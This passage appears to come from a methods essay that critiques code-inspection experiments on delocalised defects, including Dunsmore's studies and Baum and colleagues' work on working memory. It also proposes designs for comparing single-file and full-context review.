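Dunsmore took the results as further evidence that delocalised defects are hard to find, since most of them were each found by fewer than 39% of the unguided students. But the same was true of 16 of the 23 defects overall. The defect that the most unguided students found (79%) was delocalised. The code called the wrong one of two date functions. The right one was in a class the students were reading, and they may have noticed that nothing used it. Seeding a fault by redirecting a call can also leave the right function unused.

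The airline experiment compared three reading techniques, with 69 students, 23 for each technique, and 14 defects in two classes. One group answered an 18-question checklist. Another used a revised version of the systematic technique. The third worked through scenarios such as a cancelled booking and checked whether the code handled them correctly. The table shows the average share of students who found each kind of defect, calculated from Dunsmore's results.

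| Technique | Delocalised (8 defects) | Local (6 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 45% | 62% |
| Systematic | 46% | 42% |
| Scenarios | 38% | 46% |

The checklist group found the most defects overall, though the differences between groups were significant only at the 10% level. Its advantage over the systematic group came entirely from local defects. Dunsmore concluded that the systematic technique was better for delocalised defects, but its average on these was only one point above the checklist's.

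Much of that advantage came from one local defect, a parameter that a method never used. In the checklist group, 83% of inspectors found it, compared with 26% in the systematic group and 22% in the scenario group. The checklist included a question about unused parameters. Dunsmore had derived its questions from the defects in the earlier experiments, and 11 of the 14 new defects were similar to those. A single question in the instructions may therefore have changed the hit rate by more than 50 percentage points, far more than the difference between delocalised and local defects in any group. An experimenter who compares inspectors given single pieces with inspectors given full context has to give both groups the same instructions.

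### Nobody withheld the other classes

Dunsmore judged which faults were "delocalised" in all three experiments, and none of the experiments tested that judgement by having inspectors review a single piece of code on its own. In the hotel experiment, for example, students could open the rest of the system's code, the Java documentation and the original specification on a web page.

The discovery rates therefore combine students who looked up the missing information with students who didn't. Students who looked it up often still missed the defect. For most defects, no more than a quarter of those who said they had read the relevant Java documentation found the defect.

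The experiments also had no matching versions without the seeded faults, even though unguided students in the hotel experiment each reported about five false defects and only about three real ones.

Whether a defect counts as delocalised also depends on where the boundary is. One hotel defect passed arguments to a method in the wrong order. Dunsmore did not treat it as delocalised, apparently because both the call and the method were in the classes under inspection. A later experiment on working memory did classify swapped arguments as delocalised, because a reviewer has to combine two parts of the code to notice them.

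### Working memory

Working memory holds information for a short time while a person uses it, and its capacity varies between people. If finding delocalised defects requires holding several parts of a program in mind, people with more capacity should find more of them. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) tested this prediction in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* with 50 people, most of them professional developers.

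Each participant reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor. The changes contained 22 defects in total. Two of the researchers classified the defects independently and counted six as delocalised. At the end, 45 of the participants took a memory test that involved remembering letters while doing arithmetic.

Baum and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure the association between memory score and the number of defects found. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.24 for delocalised defects, which was statistically significant, and −0.01 for other defects. This is some evidence that defects labelled delocalised do place different demands on reviewers, and it comes from people who did not know how the researchers had classified the defects. It doesn't show that the delocalised defects were impossible to find from one part of the code.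 Review time was more strongly associated with the number of delocalised defects found than memory score was, with a tau of 0.44.

The experiment also shows that people are more likely to miss evidence in front of them when a change is large. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) found a pair of swapped arguments. One of the large changes had two defects of the same type, and all the code needed to find them was on the page. Of the 25 people who reviewed that change first, 9 (36%) found one and 8 (32%) found the other.

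Of the 19 people in this group who found the swap in the small change, 10 missed the first swap in the large change and 11 missed the second, even though finding one might have alerted them to look for others. The comparison is imperfect because the defects were in different code and the small change always came first. Still, the drop in detection is another reason to give people only the pieces they need in a full-context control.

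### Using people for single-piece review

A person who has found the fault with both token files in view can't then be tested fairly on one file alone, because they will remember the fault. A language model can be, in a new session. Even a different fault of the same type may no longer be a fair test for that person. In Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli's *Primers or Reminders?*, about 70% of 85 developers were prone to availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to things that come easily to mind. That result comes from a psychological test, so it doesn't show how strongly a recent bug affects code review, but it is a reason to give each person only one fault about units of time.

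The simplest design uses different people for each condition, but people vary a great deal, so one group may find the fault less often only because its reviewers are weaker. In the airline experiment, students in the checklist group found between 2 and 11 defects each. If two groups of 23 people review the same fault and about half of each group find it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups is about ±29 percentage points.

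Each person can instead review under both conditions, with a different fault in each. Half the participants could review a single piece of the token program and all the needed pieces of a program with a currency fault, while the other half review all the needed pieces of the token program and a single piece of the currency program. The order should vary too, because people tire. Participants in the experiment by Baum and colleagues spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second.

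The same reviewer can also be tested twice on one fault if the single piece comes first. The reviewer reads `verify.py`, hands in a report, and only then receives `issue.py` and the signing code. The first report is a single-piece review, which can be compared with the same person's second report. But the second report also benefits from extra time and a second look, so some participants should receive irrelevant code of the same length instead.

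Dropout can also distort the comparison. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, 92 people finished the small review, but only 50 completed the experiment. At a company whose whole development team took part, 15 of 16 people finished, compared with 35 of 76 online. The people who dropped out had less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small change. If more people give up when they have to read the whole program, those who remain will make whole-program review look better than it is.

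Experience is harder to control, because reviewers bring information that the experimenter never gave them. A developer who once fixed a bug involving seconds and milliseconds may ask about units after seeing only `expires_at`. In the data from Baum and colleagues, how often people reviewed code correlated more strongly with the number of delocalised defects they found (tau = 0.31) than with the number of other defects (tau = 0.13). Baum and colleagues removed the editor's name from the code so that participants could not easily look it up, and asked about their experience with the editor only after the reviews. An experimenter can similarly ask reviewers of `verify.py`, after they hand in their reports, what unit they thought `expires_at` used and why.

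Participants in an experiment also expect to find defects. Baum and colleagues raised the number of defects in one large change from one to nine and in the other from two to ten, and one participant wrote, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". Expecting defects probably increases both hits and false alarms. If participants still miss a fault when shown only one piece, an ordinary reviewer would probably miss it too. But a high hit rate among participants who see all the pieces may overstate what reviewers would find at work. Planting one fault per program and including plenty of clean programs makes the task more realistic but requires more reviews.

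People given several files may not read them all equally closely. In more than half of the reviews that Bacchelli (2022) describes, the reviewer began with the file shown first, so the experimenter should vary whether `issue.py` or `verify.py` comes first. An eye tracker can show which lines a person read. Di Biase and colleagues describe eye-tracking experiments in which people who spent longer reading through all the code at the start found the defect faster. In a full-context control, eye tracking could distinguish people who never looked at the line that sets the expiry from people who read it and still missed the fault.
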